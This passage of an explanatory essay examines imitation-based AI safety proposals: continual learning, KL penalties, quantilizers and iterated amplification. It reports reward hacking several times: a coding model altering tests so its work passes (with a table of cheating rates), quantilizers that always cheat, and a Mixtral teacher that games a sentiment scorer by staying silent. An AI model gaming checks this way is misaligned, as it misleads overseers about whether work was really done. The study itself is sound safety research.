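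Another critic said the problem is the transformer, and that an imitator with a different kind of memory might learn over long periods. This seems right in principle, because nothing in the cloning loss prevents a model from learning to learn. Some researchers already train transformers on records of other programs learning. A reader cited one such paper as a counterexample to Byrnes, but later agreed that its graph did not show the transformer exceeding the best performance in its training data. A decisive experiment would be to train a transformer on records that end before the original program reached its peak, and test whether the transformer keeps improving.

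Other work suggests that a system could learn after deployment by means other than imitation. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* argues that methods for continually updating a model's weights may be closer than people assume. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington and nine co-authors, 2026) investigates when a model has to change its weights to adapt and when external tools are enough.

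### Restoring the ability to learn

Byrnes had made the same argument in a discussion of *Alignment proposal*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The proposal relies on imitation being safe and involves repeatedly training models to imitate people whose abilities AI has extended. Byrnes objected that the model from the first round of imitation would lack the person's ability to keep learning. Developers could add a way for the model to learn after deployment, but it would then not be a pure imitator, so the argument from resemblance would no longer show that it was safe.

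He gave the example of a Pac-Man program that first imitates people who are kind to the game's ghosts. If it then keeps learning with the game's score as its reward, it will soon stop being kind to them.

The proposer replied that the added learning need not have a different objective, because a good enough imitator would also copy how people learn and change as they would. The two agreed that this could work in principle if developers could write down a family of learning algorithms that included human learning, then use imitation to find the one that matched a particular person. Byrnes doubts that this is practical. The proposer accepts that current imitation is not faithful enough, but sees no reason it should stay that way.

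Byrnes then asked why anyone with such a copy would need the rest of the proposal. Developers could run a million copies at 100 times human speed. They would do 100 million person-years of work in a year, a superhuman quantity even if no copy was cleverer than the original person.

The argument from resemblance would be weaker for these copies, because each would gain a century of experience in a year. The proposer acknowledged that nobody knows how a person would behave after 1,000 years. The premise that no individual has taken over the world is also weak evidence about what a million fast copies of one person would do together. Imitation can therefore be safe and still allow continued learning only if the copy's learning stays human-like well beyond the experience of anyone it could copy.

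### Penalising distance from human behaviour

Several designs try to gain some of the benefits of optimisation while staying close to human behaviour. The most common uses the objective that kept the Diplomacy agents close to human play:

average reward − λ × KL(π ‖ h),

where h is the policy that imitates people and KL(π ‖ h), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the penalty for departing from it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the same kind of best policy for language models, with each of h's probabilities reweighted by an exponential of the reward.

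The coefficient λ sets the balance between reward and resemblance to people. In the software example, the model trained to imitate people altered the tests on 1% of attempts. Altering the tests earned more reward than honest work but never fixed the bug.

| λ | Attempts that alter the tests | Average reward | Bugs really fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 31.1% | 29.5% |
| 0.2 | 16.9% | 40.1% | 24.9% |
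| 0.1 | 80.3% | 78.2% | 5.9% |

A larger λ prevents most of the cheating, but it would hold back an equally rare and equally rewarding good idea just as much. If the copy takes an action with probability p, making that action certain adds ln(1/p) nats to the divergence. A move that people play once in 10,000 games, like AlphaGo's move 37, adds 9.2 nats. If the copy guesses each of 20 two-way choices, it gets them all right about one time in a million, so making that certain adds 13.9 nats. Making a disaster with the same probability certain adds the same amount.

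This method can exceed human performance, because a program can combine many individually plausible actions into a result no person has achieved. As with the Diplomacy agents, though, the program cannot take an action that h never takes. The method's safety depends on h giving a very low probability to anything dangerous, and an imperfect copy may give dangerous actions a higher probability even if the people it copied would never take them.

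Cohen and colleagues prove that their ideal imitator has this weakness. After an unprecedented event, a policy can earn almost the maximum reward while its divergence from the imitator stays within a limit set mainly by how many bits it takes to describe the event and the reward. For the 30-bit switch, that divergence is at most about 21 nats, however carefully the demonstrators behaved. More training data helps little, because simple, unprecedented events keep occurring.

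The researchers also tested the idea on the language model Mixtral, with one copy playing a teacher and another playing a student in written conversations. They rewarded the teacher according to how positive the student's replies sounded, and limited its total divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

The teacher learned to say nothing, and the student often replied with silence. The scoring program rated each silent reply as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, because silence became likely once the pattern was established. Another language model compared the conversations and rated the original teacher above the 20-nat teacher 88.7% of the time and above the 10-nat teacher 84.7% of the time.

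A divergence limit of 10 nats lets a trained policy always do something the original model would do in about one of 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would respond with repeated silence, so the trained policy was probably further from people than from the model that imitated them. The experiment does not test the whole theory, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward, but it does show that a limit on total divergence can permit a lasting change in behaviour.

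Replacing the reference model during training, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero, loosens the limit further, because the penalty then does not limit how far the trained model can end up from the original.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference policy, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator gives it. If three models give an action 30%, 25% and 0%, the policy gives it 0%. The probabilities of all the actions can then add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the probability that the program asks a person for help. If the true model of the demonstrator is among those considered, a limit on divergence from this policy is at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the demonstrator. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a policy for a large language model, and the researchers hope only for "decently-superhuman performance"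 from it.

### Sampling from the best human-like actions

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, which limits optimisation differently, for cases where a score omits something important. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a program that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer ranks the actions a human-like policy might take by their expected score, keeps the top fraction q of the probability, and samples from what remains. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as before. For any harm measured as a cost that is never negative,

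quantilizer's expected cost ≤ (1/q) × human-like policy's expected cost.

If q is 1%, the factor is 100, so a disaster that the human-like policy causes once in a million decisions happens at most once in 10,000.

The software example reaches this limit exactly. The top 1% of the copy's attempts are the ones that alter the tests, so a 1% quantilizer always cheats, which is 100 times as often as the copy does. A 10% quantilizer cheats 10% of the time and still fixes 27% of the bugs. The bound therefore provides safety only if the risk from the original behaviour is already far below the acceptable level.

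In the three-move position, the top 1% of choices are all C, so the quantilizer wins 80% of its games. If the quality of human actions follows a bell curve, the top 1% average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. The quantilizer can therefore perform far better than its demonstrators usually do, but it will miss most discoveries that people would almost never make. If people play a move once in 10,000 positions, the quantilizer would play it at most 1% of the time.

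The bound also covers only one use of the quantilizer. If a program applies it separately to ten successive actions, a particular sequence can become up to 100¹⁰ times as likely. Applying it once to whole plans keeps the factor at 100, but the program chooses only from the top 1% of human-like plans.

The requirement that costs are never negative also matters. Suppose a human-like policy chooses equally often between two actions whose unmeasured effects are worth +1,000 and −1,000. Under pure imitation these effects cancel out on average, but a 50% quantilizer might always choose the harmful action.

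### Amplifying human judgement

Iterated amplification, which Christiano proposed, follows AlphaGo Zero's pattern of training a network to imitate a stronger version of itself, but replaces the search with a person who can delegate work to copies of the current model:

1. The person receives a difficult question and divides it into easier ones.
2. Copies of the model answer the easier questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
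4. The trainer teaches a new model to imitate the answers of the person and copies together.
5. The person uses the new model in the next round.

Suppose the first model imitates a person who works alone for an hour. In each later round, the person spends an hour on each question and delegates ten easier questions to the previous model. The second model then imitates 11 hours of work, the third 111 and the sixth 111,111, which is more than 50 working years. Each round uses imitation, but the work that the model imitates keeps improving.

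If everything went well, the model could answer any question that a very large organisation of people could answer by dividing up the work. That could be far more than any individual could answer, but it would not include questions that only an experiment could settle.

The method assumes that people can divide difficult questions into pieces that make sense separately, and that errors do not accumulate. If each piece is correct 99% of the time and any error spoils the result, a task with 111 pieces succeeds 33% of the time, and one with 1,111 pieces succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts. The person therefore has to find and correct most mistakes. The results of finished games could correct AlphaGo Zero's evaluations, but amplification has no such check when only people can judge the answer.

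It also has to preserve the person's intentions through every round, since a model that learned a subtly different aim would help train the next one. Byrnes's objection also applies here. Some problems may require one person to spend years developing new concepts, and it is not clear that thousands of short tasks done by models with frozen weights could replace that work.
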